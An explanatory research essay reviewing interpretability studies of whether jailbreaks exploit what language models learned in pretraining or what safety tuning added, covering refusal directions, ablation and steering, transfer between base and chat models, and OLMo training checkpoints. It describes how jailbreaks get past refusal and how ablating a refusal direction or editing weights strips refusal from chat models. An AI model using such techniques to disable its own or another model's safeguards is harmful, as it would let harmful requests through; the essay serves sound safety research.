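# Do jailbreaks exploit what a language model learned in pretraining or what safety tuning added?

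## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually train it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but hasn't been specifically trained in how to respond to requests. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes base models as good at broad language patterns and prone to unsafe output.

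Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) follows an openly documented recipe with two steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The recipe introduces examples of refusing harmful requests during SFT. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Safety tuning is any part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse, and an aligned model is one that has gone through it. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at any point during training.

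Safety tuning usually works, but prompts called jailbreaks can get around it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of the request. Pretraining and safety tuning both shape the model, so it isn't obvious which one causes the weakness that jailbreaks exploit. The answer matters for defence because more refusal training may do little to fix a weakness that comes from pretraining.

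### Two hypotheses from 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways for safety training to fail, and each involves both stages.

Wei and colleagues called one cause of jailbreaks "competing objectives". Developers train the same network to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. A prompt can make these goals conflict, so that a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation or would break a harmless-looking instruction. Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective. The version of reinforcement learning behind GPT-4's predecessors penalises the model for drifting from the base model and for getting worse at predicting pretraining text, so even safety training trades safety against what the model learned in pretraining.

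The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a request in an unusual form can be covered by pretraining but not by safety training. The model then interprets the request correctly and answers it as if it had received no safety training.

To test these ideas, they ran 30 attacks on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each of 32 requests adapted from the developers' own safety evaluations, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude. The controls were more informative. When they altered the one ingredient that an attack should need under the hypothesis, success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for another. Some attacks that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the weaker model could not understand the input. This fits mismatched generalisation, which predicts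 that a model becomes vulnerable to such attacks when it gains the ability to understand them. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks still worked on it.

All of this evidence is behavioural. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models' internals or training data, and they claimed only "indirect confirmation". Researchers still use the hypotheses, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually. But to tell which stage of training jailbreaks exploit, researchers need a way to find refusal inside the network.

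### Refusal as a direction

For each token, a model keeps a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. Many interpretability researchers assume that features, meaning properties of the input or of the planned output, correspond to directions in this space. If so, a feature's strength is how far the vector extends along that feature's direction, which is called the vector's projection.

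Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction. With μ as the mean vector for the harmful prompts and ν as the mean for the harmless ones, the difference of means is

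r = μ − ν

and dividing r by its length gives a vector u of length 1. Two interventions follow. Ablation removes from a vector x its projection on r:

x′ = x − (u · x) u

Steering adds the whole difference:

x′ = x + r

They ablated the direction at every layer and token, so that the model could not represent it anywhere, and steered at every token of a single layer.

Two dimensions are enough to see what this does. Let the harmful mean be (4, 5) and the harmless mean (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8). Harmful prompts have an average projection of 6.4 and harmless ones 1.4. Here is what happens to a harmful prompt at (5, 5) and a harmless one at (2, 0):

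| Prompt | Intervention | Vector after | Projection before | Projection after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful (5, 5) | Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 7.0 | 0 |
| Harmless (2, 0) | Steering | (5, 4) | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Harmless (2, 0) | Ablation | (1.28, −0.96) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Harmless (2, 0) | Subtracting r | (−1, −4) | 1.2 | −3.8 |

Steering moves the harmless prompt almost exactly to where harmful prompts lie. The last row shows why Arditi and colleagues preferred ablation to subtraction. Both switch off refusal about equally well on harmful prompts, but subtraction moves harmless prompts to where no ordinary prompt lies. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, subtraction raised the prediction loss on the model's own typical answers from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213.

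A difference of means can be computed for any two sets of prompts, so finding one proves nothing by itself. Arditi and colleagues computed one for every layer and several token positions, then used separate prompts to pick the one whose ablation reduced refusal most. They also required that steering with it could induce refusal and that ablating it barely changed the output on harmless prompts. Llama-3 8B Instruct refused 95 of 100 harmful requests before the chosen direction was ablated and 1 afterward. An automatic classifier rated 97% of its answers safe before ablation and 15% afterward. Steering with the direction made the chat models refuse harmless requests, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga.

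So the direction is necessary for refusal in these models, and adding it to an otherwise unchanged network is enough to cause refusal. Its meaning is less clear. Arditi and colleagues warned that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

That warning applies to the question of where refusal comes from. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post of April 2024 that previewed the paper, called refusal a behaviour "developed exclusively during fine-tuning". The paper still attributed the behaviour to fine-tuning, but not the direction. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions of four chat models and measured how closely the corresponding base models' activations aligned with them. The activations aligned much more closely on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, nearly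 as in the chat models. They concluded that the representation already exists after pretraining and that safety tuning repurposes it.

### What an attack might depend on

"Refusal" is therefore too broad a category, because a successful jailbreak could depend on any of four things, which may have different origins.

Jailbreaks most clearly exploit pretraining when they elicit harmful knowledge, because a model can't give dangerous instructions it never learned, and most of what it learned came from pretraining. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (2024) found that base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters can produce content about as risky as the output of models tuned for malicious purposes. Jailbreaks can also elicit harmful knowledge from safety-tuned models, so safety tuning evidently leaves much of it in place.

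Harm recognition is the internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal gate is a separate step that turns this recognition into a refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) places recognition before the gate. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) studies small internal shifts that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, even though it still recognises the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that some attacks suppress only the refusal signal, some only the harmfulness signal, and some both.

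Finally, models have general abilities, such as continuing a text in its opening style, playing a role, following instructions or reading an odd format. Pretraining supplies most of these, and instruction tuning improves them. They are harmless in themselves, and nobody would want to remove them.

The division is a simplification. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) sharply reduced a model's harmful answers under jailbreaks by deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of its parameters. The model could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain their risks, and further fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the knowledge had survived. Producing a harmful answer seems to require its own mechanism as well as knowledge of the content. Orgad and colleagues found this mechanism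 clearly separable mainly in aligned models, which suggests that safety tuning reorganises more than the gate.

The word "exploits" can refer either to the ability an attack uses or to the part of the model that fails. For example, a jailbreak might put a request in a form that safety training never covered. The model can read the request because of what it learned in pretraining, but it fails to refuse because the refusal training added by safety tuning doesn't extend to that form. Someone who says the attack exploits pretraining and someone who says it exploits safety tuning can both be right, because they are talking about different parts.

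Arditi and colleagues observed something similar inside a network. They appended one optimised string to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. The string reduced the strength of the refusal direction from a high level to about that of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. They also examined the eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but under attack they attended to the added string instead. The attack thus suppressed the refusal signal by redirecting attention, a mechanism the model uses for everything. This was one string on one small model, so it illustrates the distinction but doesn't establish how such attacks work in general.

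### Why attack success rates mislead

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. Comparing this rate between a base model and its aligned version, using the same jailbreaks, does not answer the question, because jailbreaks work by overcoming refusal and a base model may refuse very little. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful output on about half of all attempts, so jailbreaks had little refusal to overcome in that model and much more in the aligned version.

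Comparing raw success rates under attack can be very misleading. Suppose a base model answers 50 of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly and 55 under attack, while its aligned version goes from 2 to 40. The attack increases the number of requests answered by 5 in the base model and by 38 in the aligned one, even though the base model has the higher success rate under attack, at 55% against 40%.

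A test should at least measure how often the model gives harmful answers without an attack and compare that with the rate under attack. That baseline has to come from the checkpoint under study, because it differs even among aligned models. With no attack, Arditi and colleagues got harmful answers to none of their test requests from Llama-2 7B and to 9.5% from Qwen 14B. Base models need a measured baseline too, since Orgad and colleagues found that those in the Qwen family already refuse some requests. Even after the baseline is subtracted, there is a ceiling effect, because a model that already answers nearly everything has little room to get worse.

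Counting successful jailbreaks is also difficult. A base model may respond to a request with another question or with rambling text, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues had a separate category for unclear outcomes, and Arditi and colleagues scored refusal and harmfulness separately for a similar reason. The scoring method can change the results a great deal. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the automatic judge's labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 0.528 under jailbreaks, and checking those labels lowered the estimate to 0.278.

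In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) state that two success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities behind them (conceptual coherence) and if the experiment measures those quantities (measurement validity). Their example of an incoherent comparison is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing raw success rates for base and aligned models seems to have a similar problem, because the base model's rate measures how readily it produces harmful text, while the aligned model's rate measures how easily a prompt overcomes its refusal.

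### What would count as evidence

Better tests examine the model's parts separately and track them across checkpoints. If a jailbreak exploits pretraining in the strong sense, the part that fails should already exist in the base model, affect its behavior, and respond to the attack as it does in the aligned model. If the jailbreak exploits what safety tuning added, that part should be missing from the base model or have no effect there, and the attack's effect should begin at the checkpoint where tuning creates the part. A mixed result is quite possible, in which the attack uses a part present in the base model to defeat a safeguard that appears later.

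Checking whether a mechanism is already present in the base model is the easiest test, but it gives the weakest evidence. Arditi and colleagues ran such a test in an appendix. They found that base models distinguish harmful from harmless requests along the direction that chat models use for refusal, but the test does not show that base models do anything with the distinction.

Testing whether a direction causally affects the base model's behaviour requires an intervention, such as ablating the direction or steering with it. Researchers can also apply a direction found in the base model to the aligned one (forward transfer), or the reverse (backward transfer). *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports a causal test on released checkpoints of OLMo, an open model family. The base model refused little and ablation had a negligible effect, while a working refusal direction was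 present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The negligible effect in the base model was close to guaranteed, though, because ablation can't remove refusals that aren't there. Steering is a more informative test of the base model, since it could produce refusals where there were none.

The most direct test is to measure what the attack does inside the aligned model, for example how far it lowers the projection on the harmfulness direction, and then look for the same drop in the base model. This avoids the problem with success rates, because the drop can occur in a model that never refuses. The test assumes that the direction means the same thing in both models, which may not hold. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that applying three training objectives to the same base models produced refusal directions that differed from the base model's and from one another. A weaker projection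 after tuning could therefore mean that the signal weakened or that its direction changed.

Another strategy is to vary one stage of training and hold the other fixed. Chang and colleagues took 75 base models with a billion parameters each, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety tuning twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and compared which of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse. After correction for sampling noise, the failures of two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data.

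This is strong evidence that pretraining helps determine which jailbreaks work. Little of the effect comes from the data. Repeating a run from the same random seed gave models that agreed only slightly better than those from a new seed did (0.844), so much of the effect comes from how a particular run happened to turn out. The study does not show that pretraining matters more than safety tuning, because its two rounds of tuning differed only in the order of the examples. A fair comparison would have to vary the tuning as much as the pretraining.

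The effects of pretraining and safety tuning may not be fully separable. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six branches of a model that differed only in the last part of pretraining. After identical SFT, they refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. After identical DPO, one branch refused significantly more than four of the other five. The DPO comparison used only one training run per branch, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a researcher who tested only the SFT checkpoints would have concluded that the difference in pretraining did not affect refusal.

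## Refusal in base models and the swapping of refusal directions

Some base models refuse harmful requests, so safety tuning doesn't create refusal from nothing. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't declining everything. Qi and colleagues had already seen refusals from two other base models, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. *Base LLMs refuse too* added experiments on whether base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism.

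### Why a text predictor refuses

Researchers can see a base model refuse only if they give it a text in which a refusal could come next. Kissane and colleagues presented each request as part of a dialogue and left the assistant's reply blank. A refusal is a reasonable prediction when a user asks an assistant for something harmful, and a model can make that prediction without any training in how to behave.

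Small changes to the prompt format can change a base model's output considerably, and Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact refusal rates. Qwen's base model worked with the format its chat version uses. Gemma's mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until the researchers adjusted the format, partly by renaming the second speaker from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they left out the system prompt (introductory text placed before the dialogue) that its chat version, Vicuna, normally receives, because the base model might have picked up the assistant's behaviour from it.

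Their scoring adds more uncertainty. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This misses refusals worded differently, and it also counts replies that apologise for not knowing how to do what was asked. LLaMA 1 produced enough of these that Kissane and colleagues named them "incompetent refusals". The low refusal rate on harmless requests is some evidence that the models were objecting to harm, but harmful requests may also be harder to answer, and a model could be reacting to that instead.

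Other base models refuse much less. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured a refusal rate of 21% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using different harmful requests but similar scoring. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) found no refusals from Falcon3-7B-Base. Its output was unsafe 73% of the time, but much of it was degenerate text rather than real compliance. So there is no typical refusal rate for base models, and the 48% figure is an average over three models and one style of prompt.

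### Chat directions in base models

To compare how base and chat models refuse, Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model. They used the same difference-of-means method as Arditi and colleagues, but with only 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then applied both directions to the base model. Applying the chat model's direction to the base model is called backward transfer.

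Adding a refusal direction made all three base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, but they began to refuse harmless ones too. The outputs usually differed only a little depending on whether the direction came from the base or the chat model.

The effect of ablation differed between models. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating a refusal direction taken from the chat model removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that these base models already use the chat model's refusal mechanism and that fine-tuning strengthens it.

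In LLaMA 1, ablation did not stop the base model from refusing, and steering with the base model's own direction often produced incompetent refusals. Vicuna stopped refusing when the researchers ablated its own direction, as an ordinary chat model would, but not when they ablated LLaMA 1's direction in it. Kissane and colleagues took these results as a sign that fine-tuning had changed the refusal mechanism more in this older model. They also noted that LLaMA 1 often seemed "a bit dumb", so weak general ability might explain some of the difference.

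### Base directions in aligned models

The Vicuna result, which Kissane and colleagues mentioned only briefly, is a case of forward transfer. Du and colleagues made forward transfer their main test.

They used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a model with SFT only, and Meta's finished instruct model. For each, they computed candidate directions at every layer and token position from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and kept the most effective. They then ablated directions on 100 harmful test prompts and added them on 100 harmless ones. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused.

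| Model | Prompts and intervention | No intervention | Model's own direction | Base model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Harmful, ablation | 21% | 17% | – |
| Base | Harmless, addition | 1% | 59% | – |
| SFT | Harmful, ablation | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| SFT | Harmless, addition | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | Harmful, ablation | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Instruct | Harmless, addition | 0% | 100% | 8% |

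The result was clearest in the instruct model, where ablating its own refusal direction almost eliminated refusal but ablating the base model's direction had almost no effect. The base direction also had very low cosine similarity to the other two. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction.

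Du and colleagues also tested the models' truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones and survived post-training almost unchanged. When they used the base model's truthfulness direction to flip the instruct model's verdicts on statements about cities, it produced 90% of the largest possible shift, compared with 88% for the instruct model's own direction. A vector from the base model can therefore work in the instruct model, so a general incompatibility between the two networks doesn't explain the failure for refusal. The comparison is imperfect because the truthfulness prompts had the same format in every model and the refusal prompts did not.

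I would put less weight on the rest of the table, and the base rows show why.

Ablating the base model's refusal direction reduced refusals in the base model only from 21% to 17%, so it was unlikely to have much effect in another model. Du and colleagues also took this direction from a different token position than the instruct model's direction, which may account for part of the low similarity between the two.

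Ablating the SFT model's own direction left 79% of its refusals in place, so the failure of the base direction in that model is weak evidence. Yet adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT leaves a model prone to refuse and that the instruct model's preference training reduced this tendency. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the instruct model. The Allen Institute for AI tuned the SFT model and Meta tuned the instruct model, both from the same base model.

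The SFT model's refusal direction worked well in the instruct model. Ablating it cut refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The two models' refusal directions are therefore partly interchangeable, even though different organisations tuned them separately from the same base model. Both rounds of tuning may have drawn on a structure already in the base model that the base model's own refusal direction failed to capture, or the two sets of training examples may have contained similar refusals.

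Du and colleagues repeated the forward test on two of the model pairs that Kissane and colleagues had used. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, ablating the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as low as the 4% reached by ablating the chat model's own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the base direction cut refusals only from 98% to 87%, while ablating the chat model's own direction eliminated them. Addition transferred poorly in both models. Adding the base direction made Qwen refuse 27% of harmless requests and Gemma 9%, compared with 68% and 75% for the chat models' own directions. Du and colleagues count both models as failures of forward transfer, but the ablation result in Qwen doesn't fit that description.

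### How far the two studies disagree

Kissane and colleagues say that fine-tuning reinforces an existing mechanism, while Du and colleagues say that it changes the refusal direction. They drew these seemingly opposite conclusions mostly from different experiments. Kissane and colleagues applied directions to base models, except in one test on Vicuna. Du and colleagues applied base models' directions to aligned models, and cite Kissane and colleagues for the claim that directions transfer backward, from aligned models to base models.

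The results mostly agree where the experiments overlap. In Qwen, ablation transfers both ways between the base and chat models. The only forward test on LLaMA 1 failed, as did the later ones on Llama-3.1. Gemma is harder to explain, because its chat direction controls refusal in the base model but its base direction hardly affects the chat model.

Some geometry helps to explain this. Suppose refusal depends on how far the residual stream extends along a unit vector u, and a researcher intervenes with another unit vector v. Let c = u · v be their cosine similarity. If the refusal signal is a vector of length a along u, ablating v changes it to

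a u − a c v

and the projection of this on u is a(1 − c²). Adding a vector of length s along v instead raises the projection on u by sc.

| Cosine similarity c | Refusal signal left after ablating v | Signal gained by adding length s along v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.9s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.5s |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0.2s |

A vector that overlaps only slightly with the real refusal direction can therefore cause refusals if it is long enough, but ablating it leaves refusal nearly intact. This could be why steering worked in LLaMA 1 and ablation didn't. Kissane and colleagues tuned the strength of the vector they added, whereas Du and colleagues added the difference of means without rescaling it, so a base direction may have failed in Du and colleagues' addition tests partly because it was short. Ablation doesn't depend on length, so the ablation results for Gemma and Llama-3.1 are harder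 to dismiss.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the formula can't by itself explain why Gemma's transfer works only one way. One possible reason is that when a base model refuses, refusal is only slightly more likely than an answer, so removing a quarter of the signal could be enough to prevent it, while an aligned model has a wide enough margin to lose a quarter and still refuse. Another is that directions from base models may be noisier estimates, because the link between harm and refusal is weaker there. That noise would spoil forward transfer but not backward transfer.

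### What a transfer can prove

Adding an aligned model's refusal direction to a base model shows that the base model can turn this signal into a refusal, but it is weak evidence that the base model does so on its own. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so the added vector might work merely by making a refusal's opening words more likely.

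Ablating the aligned model's refusal direction in a base model is a better test, because it acts on refusals that the base model produces without help. If the refusals stop, they depended on something that overlaps with that direction. They do stop in the Qwen and Gemma base models.

Forward ablation gives the most direct evidence of where an aligned model's refusal comes from. If removing the base model's direction stops the aligned model from refusing, the aligned model still depends on something that pretraining produced. A negative result is harder to interpret. Safety tuning may have built a new mechanism, rotated the old one or added a second route to refusal, or the researchers may have extracted a poor direction from the base model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) favours a new mechanism in OLMo-3, where the tuned refusal signal only weakly resembles its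 precursor from pretraining.

A test that uses a single vector may also be too narrow. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) studied both the refusals that safety training produces and refusal in general contexts, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Even sets of five directions failed to capture all of the refusal behaviour in general contexts. A base model could share several of an aligned model's directions and still fail a test that transfers only one.

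The difference between Qwen and Gemma matters more than the average refusal rate for understanding what jailbreaks exploit. An attack that suppresses the refusal direction in Qwen's chat model probably acts on something the base model already had. In Gemma's chat model, the same kind of attack would also have to overcome whatever keeps the model refusing after the base model's refusal direction is removed. Neither study ran jailbreaks, so this is an inference from the ablations.

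### Whether chatbot text explains the refusals

All of this assumes that base models were pretrained only on human text, which is doubtful for recent models. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and its answers, including refusals, have since spread across the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. A base model that refuses may therefore be imitating models that other developers had already safety-tuned.

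Developers also change the pretraining text deliberately. For Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in these experiments, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text and mixed in instruction data. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. Even if the text contains no chatbot transcripts, filtering might encourage refusal by removing examples of people answering harmful requests. In the discussion under their post, Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that they knew too little about how Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were pretrained.

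LLaMA 1 provides a test of the objection because its web text could not have included ChatGPT's answers. The text came from crawls made between 2017 and 2020, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without chatbot text. But its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising, and ablation didn't stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. Contamination may therefore help explain why the newer base models refuse in the style of a chat model and through a similar direction. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility but say they haven't shown it, because LLaMA 1 also differs from the newer models in ability and training methods.

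A second check, posted in the same discussion, used Pythia 12B, whose pretraining corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare dialogue format and all of them with Vicuna's system prompt, although many of those refusals were incompetent. The prompt describes a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. It doesn't mention harm or refusal, so describing the speaker was enough to raise the refusal rate. However, the check included no figure for harmless requests under the same prompt, so Pythia may have been refusing everything.

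Phrase counts suggest that Pythia is very unlikely to have copied its refusals directly from chatbots. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of how models come to deny being conscious, searched several training corpora for the phrase "as an AI language model". The phrase never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later pretraining corpus, and about 2,664 times per billion in a collection of instruction-tuning examples. Phrases people use to decline are much more common in the Pile, where "I don't have access" occurs 72 times per billion tokens and "I don't have time" 226 times. A model could learn incompetent refusals from sentences like these.

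The same study suggests that a little chatbot text has a limited effect. It followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model through four trillion tokens of pretraining on data that included some chatbot text. The model learned to write about chatbots, and 74% of its first-person statements as an AI came in response to prompts for a story about one. It did not use the assistant's stock phrases by default. When given text in which an AI language model starts to list what it doesn't have, the final base model gave the word "feelings" a probability of 0.0013, and SFT raised this to 0.246.

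Denying feelings and refusing a harmful request are different behaviors, but *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found that the same base model also refuses little. A small proportion of transcripts in pretraining data evidently need not make a model refuse by default. Large amounts of instruction data, like those in Qwen2's pretraining, could have a stronger effect.

The best test would be to pretrain a model twice on the same modern corpus, once with chatbot text and once without it, and then repeat the refusal and transfer experiments on both. A rougher test could compare two existing models from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection, a 13-billion-parameter base model trained only on English text written before 1931 and a modern counterpart with the same architecture and training compute. If the older-text model refused harmful requests and had a working refusal direction, neither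 chatbots nor the modern web could be the cause. If only the modern model did, the result would be ambiguous, because modern text differs from pre-1931 text in many ways besides including chatbot transcripts.

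## When refusal appears in training: the OLMo checkpoints

Comparing a base model with its chat version can't show which stage of post-training changed refusal. That requires intermediate checkpoints, which most developers don't release. The Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints of its OLMo models from pretraining and from each stage of post-training, so researchers can follow one direction through a single model's training. Du and colleagues could not do this because different organisations had tuned the SFT and instruct models they studied.

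According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the institute trained the instruct version of OLMo 3 7B in several stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other developers' models. It then fine-tuned the result on about 2.2 million examples that were more general and did not include the reasoning, which produced the instruct model's SFT checkpoint. DPO and reinforcement learning followed. Some of the difference between the base and instruct models must therefore come from training that had little to do with refusal.

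### Moral content and refusal during pretraining

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson compared how refusal developed during OLMo 3 7B's training with how the model developed a broader ability to tell morally loaded text from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson again used a difference of means, this time between morally loaded and neutral text in each of three datasets of short stories, fables and everyday moral statements. The three resulting directions span what Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace.

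This subspace formed early in pretraining. At step 1,000, its cosine similarity with the subspace in the final base model was 0.869, and this later rose to 0.999. SFT then rotated the subspace about 40 degrees from the base model's, lowering the similarity to 0.757. DPO and reinforcement learning did not rotate it further.

Reblitz-Richardson describes this as moral comprehension that forms in pretraining and survives alignment, but "comprehension" may overstate the result. A simple classifier separated moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy at all 25 checkpoints, so the task was probably too easy to show much about what the model understands.

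For refusal, Reblitz-Richardson measured the residual stream at layer 16 of 32 on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. Each measurement was at a control token near the end of the prompt, where the chat format switches to the assistant's turn. The same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model gave a candidate precursor of the refusal direction.

The precursor and the instruct model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155, which puts them about 81 degrees apart. Two unrelated directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine of about 0.012, but that baseline is too lenient because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Reblitz-Richardson also drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and 95% of those had cosines below 0.070. The resemblance is therefore weak but stronger than chance would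 typically produce. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the low cosine.

The precursor also did not move towards the refusal direction late in pretraining. Across 13 late checkpoints, its cosine with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its cosine with the future refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Activations vary a fairly ordinary amount along the precursor, but the instruct model's refusal direction is among the 10% of directions with the least variation. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built the refusal gate largely from scratch, in a part of the residual stream that the model otherwise hardly uses.

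### Whether a low cosine means a new mechanism

Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly contrasts the 0.999 for moral content with the 0.155 for refusal, but these numbers cover different periods. The first compares two points in pretraining, and the second compares the base model with the instruct model. Comparing like with like gives a less dramatic picture:

| Points compared | Moral subspace | Refusal direction |
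| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in pretraining and end of pretraining | 0.869 (step 1,000), rising to 0.999 | 0.93, rising to 1.0 (late checkpoints only) |
| End of pretraining and after tuning | 0.757 | 0.155 |

Both settle during pretraining, and tuning then moves both, though it moves refusal much further. The contrast therefore still holds, but the right comparison is 0.757 against 0.155. The refusal measurements start late, which leaves a gap in the top row, so they don't show whether the precursor was closer to the eventual refusal direction earlier in pretraining.

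The choice of token could account for part of the remaining difference. The moral directions are averages over the words of a passage, which a base model handles as well as a chat model does. The refusal directions come from a single control token, the last one before the instruct model's reply, and the base model has had no post-training to teach it that role. Kissane and colleagues found that base models' refusals depend heavily on the dialogue format, so a direction taken at an unfamiliar token may be a poor guide to how the base model refuses.

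Researchers could test this with a control, by computing the direction for an unrelated contrast, such as the language or topic of a request, at the same token in both models. If the cosine between those two directions also fell to about 0.15, the low figure for refusal would be better evidence about the token than about refusal. If it stayed near 0.75, the case for a new mechanism would be much stronger.

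It's also uncertain what the precursor represents. It separates harmful from harmless prompts in a base model, and if that model seldom refuses, the direction might represent harm and contain little refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction and a later refusal direction within one finished model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. That is almost the same as the 0.155 in OLMo, even though no training separates the two directions. The OLMo figure could therefore reflect the difference between two features that coexist, in which case it is a poor measure of how far one feature moved.

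The two rounds of fine-tuning are a further complication, because reasoning training could rotate directions whether or not it included refusals. The Allen Institute has released other OLMo 3 models that may help separate these effects. It trained them by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, some on mathematics alone and some on code alone. Those models would show how far the precursor direction drifts without refusal training, although reinforcement learning may move it less than fine-tuning would.

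A more basic problem with the instruct model's direction is its odd causal role at layer 16. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from that layer's output, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. Removing random directions changed no decisions, so this direction clearly affects refusal, but removing it doesn't simply turn refusal off.

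Refusal disappeared only under a different intervention, an edit to the model's weights at layer 19. In one test, this edit reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero. That baseline left little refusal to remove, and it was low partly because the requests included borderline ones. But the same kind of edit reduced refusal from 57.5% to zero on a set of clearly harmful requests, so the low baseline doesn't undermine the result. The low baseline does show that OLMo 3 7B Instruct refuses much less than most chat models, and its refusal mechanism may not be typical.

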